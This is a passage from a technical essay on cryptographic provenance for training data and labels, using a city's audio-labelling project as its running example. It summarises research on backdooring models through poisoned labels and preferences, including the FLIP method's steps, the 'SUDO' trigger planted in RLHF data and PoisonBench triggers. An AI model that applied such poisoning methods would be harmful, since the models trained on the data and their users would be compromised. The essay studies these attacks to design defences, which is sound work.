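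The developers also converted 100 LIDC-IDRI scans to the new format, and the result passes all 21 of the standard's rules. The original project had anonymised its readers, so the provenance files list only a "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel". The outlines are a consensus that no single radiologist drew. A voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, counts as part of a nodule if at least 50% of readers included it. This description is ambiguous when only two of the four readers marked a nodule. If the percentage refers to all four, both have to include the voxel, but if it refers to those two, one is enough. An attestation with the digest of the conversion code would settle the question.

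The standard does not describe signatures. The converted dataset has a SHA-256 checksum for the whole archive, which can show that a download is intact but not who vouches for any outline. Each provenance file identifies its scan by file name instead of by digest, so the file cannot be used to detect a swapped scan.

### Repeating the training run

The last step, from the shards to the model, is the hardest to check. A signed statement about the training data may be false, and Akgül and colleagues cite research showing that tests on a trained model can neither confirm nor rule out that it learned from a particular record.

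A verifier can repeat the training instead. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a *proof of training data* as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier of the data that produced a set of weights. The trainer commits to the random seed in advance, so it cannot try many shuffles and keep the most useful one. The verifier can also test whether a given example was used recently in training, because a network temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier work on proofs of training. However, Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that the trainer has to show the verifier the whole dataset.

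*OVIG* tested the overfitting check against a stronger attack, in which the trainer nudges each update towards chosen wrong answers. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the attack passed the check and changed 86% of the targeted answers. *OVIG* tested only this check, not the full protocol, and it proposes a competing method.

Even an honest rerun seldom gives identical weights, because computers round their results and different GPUs add numbers in different orders. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ gives 1. The verifier therefore can't just compare digests, and has to decide how large a difference is innocent. *OVIG* does this as follows:

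1. The model's owner publishes the Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset, along with the seeds, the order of the data and the other settings.
2. The owner measures how much honest runs differ on various GPUs and sets a limit.
3. The trainer saves the state of the model at regular intervals, say every 2,000 steps, and commits to all the saved states.
4. A random draw then selects some of the intervals.
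5. A committee repeats each selected interval from its saved starting state.
6. The committee compares the gradients at its own end state with those at the trainer's, and rejects the run if they differ by more than the limit.

The overhead test trained 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters. For a run of a million steps with 5% of the intervals checked, verification would add 14.3% to the computation. No attack succeeded in the tests, which included skipped data, outdated updates and the nudging attack. That result applies only to intervals that the committee repeats, so an attack in an unselected interval goes undetected.

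Suppose the city's trainer takes 100,000 steps with 100 clips each, or ten passes over the data. The run has 50 intervals, and a 5% audit selects three. If the trainer has flipped 48 truck labels throughout the run, each interval contains about ten of them, so the committee will almost certainly audit some. But *OVIG* doesn't test whether ten wrong labels among 200,000 would push the gradients past the limit. If the trainer confines the attack to a single interval, the audit misses it 94% of the time.

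*OVIG* relies on a deposit to deter such gambles. The trainer forfeits money after a failed check, and the deposit must be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. Under its formula, if cheating has a 6% chance of detection and an honest trainer has a 0.5% chance of being wrongly rejected, each extra dollar the sabotage is worth adds about $17 to the required deposit. This works on a contractor who wants to save on computing, but is less convincing against an attacker who would pay a great deal for a model that misses trucks. The scheme also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it offers no privacy for the data the committee sees.

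### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The trainer expresses each training step as a large set of equations and proves that some data both satisfy the equations and match the published commitment. The verifier can check this proof without the dataset or a committee.

The proofs by Akgül and colleagues cover individual labels, because each leaf of their Merkle tree is a hash of one example, its label and its metadata. To keep the equations manageable, they prove only fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA), a method that freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. They also replace some functions with approximations, which raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2% to 3%. The final proof is about 4 MB, and a laptop checks it in about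 0.2 seconds.

Proving a run of 10,000 steps takes almost two days, even at 16.8 seconds per step, the lower of the reported times. The figures also need confirmation. The experimental setup lists datasets, adapter sizes and hardware but not the base model, so readers can't tell what size of model was timed. It also describes one pass over 200,000 examples in batches of 64, which is 3,125 steps, but the results are for passes of 10,000 steps.

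In May 2025, Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded that no proof system had yet scaled to large models with reasonable overhead. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that the earlier system Kaizen needed 882 seconds for a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. The paper claims that its own system can certify a much larger model in less time. The comparison uses figures that each system's developers published for their own models and datasets, so the systems were not tested under the same conditions.

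| Method | Model in the cost test | Cost | The verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OVIG* | 24.9 million trained parameters of Qwen3-4B | 14.3% more computing | An honest committee majority, a sufficient deposit and access to the data |
| Akgül and colleagues | Adapters on an unnamed language model | 17 to 31 seconds per step | The proof system and the approximations |
| Kaizen, as cited by *zkLLMPoT* | VGG-11 | 882 seconds per step | The proof system |

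A buyer also has to check exactly what a proof covers. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model's answers to a dataset whose metadata an authority has signed. One part of its proof shows that the provider correctly multiplied the change in the model's weights by numbers derived from the metadata. Anyone can do that multiplication for any weights, so this part doesn't show that training on the signed data produced the weights.

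Proofs of fine-tuning begin with a finished base model. They can show that training on the city's labels turned that model into the fine-tuned one, but not which labels or texts went into training the base model.

### Labels and answers from models

A model can also supply the training data. Its outputs need the same kind of record as an annotator's judgements, with a digest of the model's weights in place of the annotator's name, plus the prompt and sampling settings. Without this record, a team might rely on inspecting the outputs and keeping whatever looks harmless.

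Experiments on *subliminal learning* by Cloud and colleagues (2025) show why inspecting training data may not be enough. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the teacher's outputs, which never mentioned cats. In some cases, the student came to name cats as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they did not see it when the teacher and student came from different base models.

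A person who read every number would have had no reason to reject any of them. A signed record of the teacher and its instructions would have given that person a reason, and let a team find and remove everything the teacher had produced. The record should also include the base model, so that the team can see whether the teacher and the student are related.

It is uncertain how far the result applies to labels. The students learned from generated text, while a vehicle label is one choice out of six, which leaves a model far less room to pass on a trait. Preference datasets are closer to the experiment because their answers often come from language models. Even if a person makes every comparison, the student trains on the text of the answers. The record for each pair should therefore identify the model that wrote each answer as well as the annotator who compared them.

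The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA. The paper studies open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, the same generated data could be risky under one training method and harmless under another, which is a reason to record the method in the training attestation.

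## From a valid signature to a correct label

With signed records, a repeatable vote and an attested training run, a buyer can trace the city's model back to single judgements. Suppose the buyer opens annotator 17's record for clip 1, finds the label "truck" and a valid signature, and concludes that the clip contains a truck. That conclusion depends on a chain of six statements:

1. The signature verifies with annotator 17's registered public key.
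2. Only annotator 17 controlled the private key.
3. Annotator 17 heard the clip and read the instructions whose digests are in the record.
4. "Truck" was annotator 17's own judgement.
5. Annotator 17 was honest and competent.
6. The label is correct.

Cryptography makes it practically certain that the signature matches the key, but it only partly supports the claim that nobody else used the key. Nobody can guess the key, but annotator 17 can lend an unlocked laptop to a cousin, so the city might also look for sessions that overlap or last 20 hours. Cryptography fixes which clip and instructions the record refers to, though not what annotator 17 heard or read. It provides no evidence about whose judgement the label reflects, the annotator's honesty or skill, or the vehicle in the clip.

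Let $f_i$ be the chance that statement $i$ is false when all the statements before it are true. Then

$$P(\text{label wrong})\le f_1+f_2+f_3+f_4+f_5+f_6$$

This is an upper limit, because the cousin may recognise the truck too. A good signature scheme brings $f_1$ close to zero, but a stronger scheme does not reduce the other five terms.

### A page that plays one clip and signs another

A dishonest platform administrator wants clip 88, a recording of a truck, to enter the training data labeled "car". The administrator changes the annotation page so that it plays clip 203, a recording of a passing car, whenever the platform assigns clip 88. Annotator 17 hears a car and clicks "car". The page puts the digest of clip 88 into the record, which is signed with annotator 17's own key. The signature is valid, the digest matches the stored recording, and the guideline and project fields are correct.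 All three annotators hear the same substitute, so the vote is unanimous.

A separate signing program that displays only the label doesn't help here, because the label on its screen is the one the annotator chose. The program has to play the clip itself, from the same bytes it hashes. The city then has to trust that program instead of the page, which is easier if outsiders can read the program's source code and rebuild it. As a cheaper check, the city can have other people label a random sample of clips through an independent audio player and compare the answers.

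The mismatch between what an annotator saw and what they signed can also be accidental. If a page cuts off long answers, an annotator may compare only the opening paragraphs but sign a record whose digests cover the full texts. Even an audio player that accurately reports what it played can't show that annotator 17 was wearing the headphones.

### Judgements that come from a chatbot

Annotators paid per task have a reason to let a language model do the work. In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise abstracts. They recorded keystrokes, ran a classifier for machine-written text, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

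More recent measurements vary widely. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compares responses to the same five-minute survey on two marketplaces, with the same entry requirements. Its detection rules flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%). The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Prolific funded that study and made its detection tool.

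*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on the chat histories of Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these workers, 68.4% had used it to help with a submission at least once, but far fewer had done so for a substantial share of their work. In 40% of the assisted submissions, the worker had only one exchange with ChatGPT. An annotator might therefore judge 49 comparisons alone and give the fiftieth to ChatGPT because it is difficult.

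These studies count different things (workers who ever used a model, flagged participants, flagged responses), so their percentages don't form a trend. But they suggest that the rate of model use depends heavily on where a project recruits. It probably depends on the task too, since a worker has much more reason to open a chatbot when comparing two 800-word answers than when choosing one of six vehicle types after a short clip.

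Detection is also weakest for comparisons. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers had noticed machine-written responses. Their most common clues were in the text, such as an AI-like style or a strong similarity between several workers' answers. A preference label is a single click, so it has no writing style to check. The city could log pasting and response times, or look for annotators whose choices match a particular chatbot's much more closely than they match their colleagues'. A very good annotator might match a very good chatbot, so a close match is only a reason to look further.

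### Backdoors made from labels alone

Some annotators use their right to label as a means of attack. In a *backdoor* attack, the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger that the attacker has chosen. The usual recipe puts the trigger into some training images and changes their labels, which an annotator can't do without write access to the images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing the labels is enough. Their method, FLIP, has three steps:

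1. The attacker trains models on a private copy of the dataset with the usual backdoor in it, and saves their parameters along the way.
2. Starting from saved parameters $\theta_k$, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses the backdoored data and leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the original images with trial labels and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker adjusts the trial labels to minimise

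$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}$$

so that clean images with false labels push the model in nearly the same direction as the backdoor would.

3. The trial labels give every class a score for each image. The attacker flips the labels of the images where a wrong class beats the right one by the widest margin.

Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 images in ten classes. With 1,000 false labels (2%), the model classified 99.4% of test truck images with a faint wave pattern as "deer", while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to 90.7%. With 300 false labels, the attack worked on 54.9% of the truck images.

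Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the experiment with 1,500 flips and got 99.7%. A second trigger, a small patch, worked on only 32.4% of images, compared with the published 99.9%, but they put the patch in one corner, while Jha and colleagues had used all four. Dey and Islam also found that 1,297 of the 1,500 flips were on trucks. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images of trucks, so flipping 3% of all labels changed 26% of the truck labels, about the same share as in Dahme's experiment on traffic audio.

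The city's majority vote makes such an attack much more expensive. If the attacker controls a share $p$ of the annotators and the city assigns clips at random, the attacker has at least two of the three votes on a fraction

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

of the clips. With 10% of the annotators this is 2.8%, and reaching 26% of the trucks would take about a third of the annotators. Even then the attacker would have to make do with whichever trucks the assignment provided, whereas FLIP selects the most useful images from the whole dataset. Every record in the attack would still carry a valid signature.

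### Poisoned preferences

Preference datasets are more exposed to poisoning if the same person writes the prompt and ranks the answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated a malicious annotator in such a dataset by adding the secret word "SUDO" to harmful prompts and marking the more harmful answer as better. After they changed 212 conversations, or 0.5% of the data, the reward model's accuracy at scoring the safe answer higher fell from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present.

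Getting the behaviour into the finished chatbot took about 5% of the data, ten times as much as corrupting the reward model. During reinforcement learning the attacker no longer labels the answers, and the model has to happen to generate harmful ones before the corrupted reward model can reward them. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers. A project that does this can require signatures from two different keys on each comparison.

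In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) attacked 22 language models. In one test, they added "What do you think?" to the prompts in 3% of a preference dataset and had another model work a name, such as Tesla or Trump, into the preferred answers. They then measured how much more often the trained model mentioned the name when a prompt ended with that question. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from 0.67 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9b to 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14b. Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the increase was 31 points with 7 billion parameters, 78 with 14 billion and 54 with 32 billion.

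That attacker rewrites prompts and answers, so signed digests of each pair would expose changes made after signing. But a vendor that supplies the pairs could sign the poisoned versions.

Newer work confirms that the threat remains, though the final step of changing what a model writes is hard. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the PoisonBench procedure, poisoning 10% of the pairs to teach a model to disparage AI whenever the subject comes up. Both tested models disparaged AI more often after training and still improved on the ordinary benchmark, which gives a developer a reason to keep the poisoned data. They learned to rate the attacker's answers higher, but this carried over only partly to the text they wrote.

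These percentages don't give a safe limit. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) shows how an annotator who can only choose between the two answers could carry out a planned attack with fewer flips and still teach the same reward function. *SAFER* (2025) cites an earlier attack that needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels. Yang and colleagues propose versions of DPO that withstand a limited number of flips, including malicious ones, so a project that uses them has to guess how many flips to expect.

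### Auditing labels before training

A team can also look for labels that don't fit their items. Older defences search for them inside a model trained on the suspect labels, and that model has already learned to agree with the false ones. Dey and Islam instead use DINOv2, a public network that turns an image into a list of numbers $f_i$ and never sees the dataset's labels. They average these lists over each class to get a typical member $\mu_c$, and then score every image by

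$$p(i)=\max_c\langle f_i,\mu_c\rangle-\langle f_i,\mu_{y_i}\rangle$$

where $y_i$ is the assigned label and $\langle\cdot,\cdot\rangle$ measures similarity. The score is high when another class fits much better than the assigned one. The team deletes the images with the highest scores and trains on the rest. A refined version, which leaves the least typical images out of each average, gave these results beside SPECTRE, the defence that Jha and colleagues recommend:

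| Backdoor | Defence | Images deleted | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck → deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck → deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck → deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog → cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog → cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog → cat | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

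Even a model trained on clean labels mistakes 6.1% of the marked dogs for cats, so the attack accounts for about 18 points of the last figure. To see why dogs were harder, Dey and Islam counted the images that could be given the false label and still match the labels of at least half their nearest neighbours. They found 265 dogs and no trucks. By that reasoning, the audit should protect a city well against trucks passing as motorcycles, but less well against trucks passing as buses.

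An attacker who knows the scoring rule can also choose label flips that score as ordinary. In the dog-to-cat test, the audit then found only 1.4% of the flips, although restricting which labels could be flipped also weakened the backdoor.

### Honest errors that a digest preserves

A label can be wrong even if everybody acted honestly. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined the test sets of ten widely used datasets. They used a method called *confident learning* to flag labels that conflicted with a model's confident predictions, then had crowd workers check the flagged items. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the datasets, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection.

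Language-model tests have the same problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain an error, and released their corrected annotations.

A file that matches the digest of the original ImageNet labels contains every one of these errors, and a job that pins that digest rejects the corrected file. Both versions can have valid signatures, and only evidence about the images can show which one is better.

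Tools for finding accidental label errors are also a poor defence against deliberate ones. Dey and Islam ran confident learning against the dog-to-cat backdoor and deleted as many images as in their own audit. The attack still succeeded 67.3% of the time, compared with 25.7% after their audit in the same test.

The city's best further check is evidence that doesn't come from listening, such as footage from a camera at the junction. Some clips have no correct label. If a truck and a bus pass together and the vocabulary allows only one label, the annotators can only follow whatever rule the guidelines give.

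### Four checks and their assumptions

Projects commonly use repeated labelling, known-answer items and per-class tests to judge labels, and some designs add commit-and-reveal voting.

| Check | Evidence it adds | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated labelling | One person's mistake or lie rarely decides the label | Annotators err independently |
| Known-answer items | The annotator is attentive and able to do the task | The answers are right, and annotators can't recognise the items |
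| Per-class tests | The model has learned each class | The test labels are right, and the test includes the inputs under attack |
| Commit-and-reveal | Annotators didn't copy votes that were already visible | Annotators don't confer in private |

Suppose each annotator mistakes a truck for a car 10% of the time. If they err independently, a majority of three is wrong for 2.8% of trucks. If all three copy the same chatbot's answer and it errs 10% of the time, the majority is wrong for 10% of trucks. The records look the same in both cases, with three valid signatures from three different people.

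Known-answer items are clips whose labels the city has already confirmed, mixed in with ordinary work. Say annotator 17 gets 100 of them, picked at random, and calls every truck a car. Trucks make up 2.7% of the clips, so the chance that the 100 include at least one truck is

$$1-0.973^{100}\approx 94\%$$

If annotator 17 mislabels only one model of truck, which accounts for 1% of all trucks, the chance that known-answer items catch the errors is below 3%. The city should therefore deliberately choose known-answer items from rare and important groups. It shouldn't dismiss anyone for getting a single item wrong, since honest annotators get some wrong too.

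Per-class tests would have exposed the attack in Dahme's experiment, but they can miss a backdoor because ordinary test clips don't contain the trigger. And if the same annotators labelled the test clips, a mistake they all make will count as a correct answer.

Commit-and-reveal stops annotators from waiting to see how others vote. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for checking the reasoning of AI systems and lists data annotation among its uses. Each voter first submits only a hash of their vote combined with a secret random number, much as the city commits to its test labels, and reveals both the vote and the number after the deadline. Voters who don't reveal lose a deposit. Because the hash doesn't cover the voter's name, a voter can submit a copy of somebody else's hash, wait for that person to reveal, and then send the same vote and random number. Including the voter's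 name and the item's digest in the hash prevents this. The scheme doesn't stop voters from privately telling each other their votes before they commit.

A fair vote can also be unreliable. Huang and colleagues assume that human experts err 30% of the time and that up to 10% are malicious, and they require a two-thirds majority. At those limits, a single vote is right with probability $0.9\times0.7=63\%$, which is less than two thirds. If every vote has equal weight, adding human voters therefore lowers the chance that the right answer gets the required majority, from 69% with three voters to 56% with nine. The design also fines some voters who disagree with the result, so an expert who is right when most are wrong can lose money.

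### The claim that hashes prevent poisoning

Stokes and colleagues present VAMP, their system of signed manifests, as a way to prevent data poisoning. They contrast it with statistical detection, which produces false alarms and misses attacks. They write that once hashes have authenticated the datasets, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured".

The claim is right about a thief who edits shard 417 after the city has signed it. A hash can detect a single flipped label among a million, which no statistical audit could do.

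The claim fails for the label-only backdoor, the annotator with the secret word, and the page that plays the wrong clip. In all three cases the false labels exist before the publisher computes a hash, and the publisher signs them in good faith. Stokes and colleagues also assume that the computers running VAMP are secure. Their conclusion, that VAMP mitigates "one class of data poisoning attacks" (changes made after signing), is narrower than their title.

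C2PA more carefully says that its credentials "help prevent" poisoning. But in its guidance it also counts adding malicious data as poisoning, and a hash made after the data is added can't reveal that.

### Removing one annotator's work

A defender of signatures can answer that they let the city trace a bad label to the annotator who signed it. Once the city finds that an annotator's work is bad, it can find everything else that annotator signed.

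Suppose 300 annotators filed 10,000 records each, and somebody who has taken over annotator 17's account labels every truck "car". Those 10,000 clips include about 270 trucks. If the other two annotators on each clip err 10% of the time, at least one of them agrees with the false vote on $1-0.9^2=19\%$ of these trucks. About 51 final labels are therefore wrong, compared with about 8 if annotator 17 had been as reliable as the others. The city can repair the damage as follows:

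1. It compares each annotator with the others, class by class. Where both colleagues chose "truck", annotator 17 always chose "car", while most annotators did so about 10% of the time.
2. It collects all 10,000 records that annotator 17's key signed and sets them aside.
3. It sends those clips to somebody else and runs the vote again.
4. It signs a new manifest, and uses the provenance records to find and retrain every model that learned from the old labels.

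If only a username in a CSV column had identified who made each label, the attacker could have filed the false labels under annotator 18's name, and the city would have thrown out an innocent person's work.

Attribution also makes a statistical audit more useful, because flagged labels can be counted for each annotator. To catch 90% of the dog-to-cat flips, Dey and Islam's audit had to delete 3,432 images, of which 2,082 had correct labels, so a single flag is weak evidence that a label was flipped. Suppose 100 annotators labelled 500 images each, five of them made all the flips, and the false alarms were spread evenly among all 100. Each of the five would have about 290 flagged labels, and each honest annotator about 21.

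All this works only if somebody notices a problem and each key belongs to one person. If five people share an account and one of them is malicious, the city has to discard the work of all five or keep the bad labels. If the vendor signs everything with its own key, the city may have to discard everything the vendor delivered.

False identities cause the opposite problem. One person with 100 accounts can file a few false labels from each, so that no account stands out, and may sometimes hold two of the three votes on a clip. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, 20 of the 49 participants on Mechanical Turk had closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. That may point to coordination, although colleagues in one office can also have related addresses. Signatures can show that one key made two records, but not that two keys belong to different people. The city has to check identities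 before it registers keys, and it should avoid assigning the same clip to accounts that share an employer or address.

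## Keys, costs and corrections in large annotation projects

The city can remove annotator 17's bad labels only if annotator 17 has a separate key, so 300 annotators need 300 keys. Computers can make and check the signatures in minutes. Managing the keys, correcting labels without setting off false alarms, and protecting the signers' privacy take far more work.

### The cost of three million signatures

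Josefsson and Liusvaara (2017), in *Edwards-Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (EdDSA)*, give the length of an Ed25519 signature as 64 bytes and that of a public key as 32. For ML-DSA-65, the quantum-resistant scheme that Dahme uses, NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based Digital Signature Standard* lists signatures of 3,309 bytes and public keys of 1,952. The city's storage needs depend mostly on how many records share a signature:

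| What the city has signed | Signatures | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every annotation record | 3,000,000 | 192 MB | 9.9 GB |
| Each annotator's daily batch of 500 | 6,000 | 384 KB | 19.9 MB |
| The whole set, once | 1 | 64 bytes | 3.3 KB |

With full-length digests, each seven-field annotation record takes about 345 bytes, so all 3,000,000 records take about 1 GB. Signing each record with Ed25519 adds about a fifth to that. Using ML-DSA-65 instead adds 9.9 GB, nearly ten times the size of the records, but that is only 1% of the size of the city's terabyte of audio and costs less than a dollar a month to store at ordinary cloud prices.

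With ML-DSA-65, signing records in batches saves space even if every record carries its own Merkle proof, because the 288-byte proof is less than a tenth as long as a signature.

Wizwand's *Signing on ENV-2 Docker Linux* (2026), from a website that collects benchmark results, gives median signing times, and Wizwand's *Verification on ENV-2 Docker/Linux* (2026) gives the times for checking signatures. Multiplying them by three million gives rough totals for one processor core:

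| Operation | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign one record | 29 microseconds | 86 microseconds |
| Sign 3,000,000 | 87 seconds | 258 seconds |
| Check one record | 91 microseconds | 40 microseconds |
| Check 3,000,000 | 272 seconds | 120 seconds |

These second-hand figures come from a single test environment, but they agree in direction with those of the internet company Cloudflare. In Cloudflare's comparison with ML-DSA-44, a smaller version of the same scheme, Ed25519 takes 0.15 times as long to sign and 1.3 times as long to verify. A training project signs each record once and may check it before every run, so ML-DSA's faster checking is a small advantage.

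Hashing the records is faster still. At the slowest rate Gan and Ghodsi measured on a processor, 1 GB takes about three seconds, plus some overhead for starting three million separate hashes. They estimate that storing a 64-byte digest and a source identifier for every sample would add 6.5% to CIFAR-10 and 5% to HellaSwag. The percentage would be much higher for labels. The city's final labels are only 64 bytes each, so storing a digest beside each one would double the size of the files. A Merkle tree avoids this because a program can recompute the digests from the labels when needed.

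ML-DSA has one peculiarity that can trip up developers. The signing program generates a candidate signature, discards it if it could leak information about the private key, and tries again. NIST gives an average of 5.1 attempts for ML-DSA-65, so the chance of needing more than $n$ attempts is about

$$\left(\frac{4.1}{5.1}\right)^n$$

If a developer stopped the program after 20 attempts to keep the annotation page responsive, about 1.3% of signings would fail, or 38,000 of the city's records. In *Security Considerations for ML-DSA*, a draft for internet engineers, Connolly (2026) advises against any limit and notes that the standard forbids one below 814 attempts.

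### Signatures that must last for decades

Dahme chose ML-DSA for long-lived records because a future quantum computer might be able to forge Ed25519 signatures. Josefsson and Liusvaara agree that such a computer would break Ed25519 but consider it "perfectly safe" against ordinary computers. Connolly doubts that a large enough quantum computer exists yet.

Connolly distinguishes the "harvest-now, forge-later" threat from the similar-sounding threat to encryption, in which an attacker records secret messages today and decrypts them years later. A forged signature causes harm only if somebody still trusts the key when the forgery appears. If the city checks its labels and trains a model in 2027, records forged in 2040 can't affect that model. They could mislead anyone who goes back to the archive in 2040, perhaps to retrain the model or to settle a dispute over who supplied a bad label. By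 then an attacker could sign new "car" records as annotator 17 and date them 2026.

The city can prevent this without storing 9.9 GB of signatures. Annotators can sign with Ed25519, and the city can then place their records and signatures under a Merkle root and sign that root once with ML-DSA-65. A record forged in 2040 would carry a valid Ed25519 signature but would not belong under the 2026 root. The method relies on the hash function, and Dahme notes that SHA-256 keeps 128 bits of security even against Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum method for searching.

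The city has to sign the root before quantum computers can forge the older signatures, or it could certify forgeries. A trusted timestamp doesn't remove this deadline if the time-stamping authority signs with a vulnerable algorithm, because an attacker could forge the timestamp too.

Dahme's case is therefore convincing for manifests, the only thing Dahme proposes to sign this way, but much weaker for single records that a signed manifest already covers. A cautious city could guard against an undiscovered flaw in the newer algorithm by signing each manifest with both algorithms and requiring both signatures to pass, which adds 64 bytes.

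### Keys for people who stay a few weeks

No signature scheme establishes who owns a public key, as Connolly points out, so the city has to maintain the register itself. If checking one person's identity and setting up their key takes 20 minutes of staff time, registering the city's 300 annotators would take 100 hours. Registering a workforce the size of HelpSteer3-Preference's, with more than 6,400 people, would take over 2,100 hours, more than a year's work for one employee.

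Enrolment has four steps:

1. The city checks the new annotator's identity.
2. The annotator's device generates a key pair and sends only the public key to the city.
3. The city sends a random number, and the device signs it with a domain tag for enrolment.
4. The city checks this signature and adds the public key to a signed register, with the annotator's number, the project and an end date.

The third step shows that the annotator holds the private key. Without this step, someone could register a colleague's public key as their own and claim payment for the colleague's records.

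Shared devices weaken the link between a key and a person. If three shifts of annotators share 50 computers and each key stays on its computer, a signature identifies only the computer. The project could give each annotator a hardware token that holds their key and requires a PIN. Some annotators will still leave their token in the computer at the end of a shift or lend it to a colleague who forgot theirs.

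*Lost keys* can be replaced without invalidating old signatures. If annotator 17 forgets the PIN, the city closes the old key and registers a new one under the same number. Checking the old signatures requires only the old public key, so the city must keep every closed public key for as long as it keeps the records. A lost laptop is more serious because whoever finds it may be able to use the key. The city should treat that key as stolen from the moment the annotator last had the laptop.

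When annotators leave, the city closes their keys and the signing program erases the private halves. In projects with many departures, some accounts will be overlooked. Certificates that expire after a week limit the damage because those accounts then stop working automatically.

Subcontractors add a link to the chain of certificates. The city certifies the vendor's key, the vendor certifies the subcontractor's, and the subcontractor certifies its annotators'. Any company in the chain can register workers who don't exist. The city can limit this by writing the project, an end date and a maximum number of annotators into each certificate. A subcontractor limited to 40 annotators then can't register 400, though some of the 40 may still be fake.

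*Revocation* means telling every verifier that a key is no longer trustworthy. The city publishes a signed list of closed keys with the date and reason for each, because old records signed with a retired key are still good, while those signed with a stolen key may not be. An attacker who can serve an outdated list can make a stolen key look valid, so the list, like a manifest, needs a version number and an expiry time.

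### One stolen key

On 10 June, malware copies annotator 17's private key. The annotator notices nothing and keeps working until 20 June, when the city discovers the malware and closes the key. The city then finds 10,000 records with valid signatures from that key. Its daily batches have trusted timestamps, which sort the records into three groups:

| Records | Timestamp | Date written in the record | Decision |
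|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Before 10 June | Before 10 June | Keep |
| 2,000 | 10 to 20 June | 10 to 20 June | Distrust |
| 1,000 | After 20 June | May | Reject |

Each of the 2,000 records from the middle period may be the annotator's or the thief's, and nobody can tell which from the signatures. The last 1,000 are forgeries that the thief backdated to May. They duplicate assignments that annotator 17 had already completed, so rejecting them leaves no gaps.

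In general, the city can keep a record if

$$t_{\text{stamp}}+a<t_{\text{theft}}$$

where $a$ is the accuracy of the timestamp and $t_{\text{theft}}$ is the *earliest* time at which the theft could have happened. If investigators can establish only that the malware arrived some time after 1 May, the city has to use 1 May and distrust most of the 7,000 records too.

Without reliable times, the city must distrust all 10,000, because the thief could have backdated any of them. For each of the 1,000 duplicated assignments, the city has two validly signed answers and no way to choose between them. Arrival times in the platform's database solve the problem only if the thief couldn't change them.

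The city only has to relabel the doubtful clips on which the other two annotators disagree. When they agree, their votes decide the majority whatever the third record contains. If each of them is wrong 10% of the time, independently, they disagree on about 18% of clips, so about 360 of the 2,000 doubtful clips need a new vote. Without reliable times, 9,000 clips are in doubt and about 1,620 need a new vote.

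### A relabelling round

Most changes to a dataset are legitimate. Over one autumn, the city might change its guidelines, merge two classes, correct some labels, move to a new file format and repack its shards.

The city changes its guidelines so that annotators count pickups as cars instead of trucks. Every old record contains the digest of the old guidelines. The signatures still verify, but a program that expects the new digest rejects all 3,000,000 records, including those of motorcycles, which the change doesn't affect. The city can send only the clips with at least one "truck" vote back to annotators. For the others, it signs a statement that the old guidelines remain acceptable, and the program accepts either digest.

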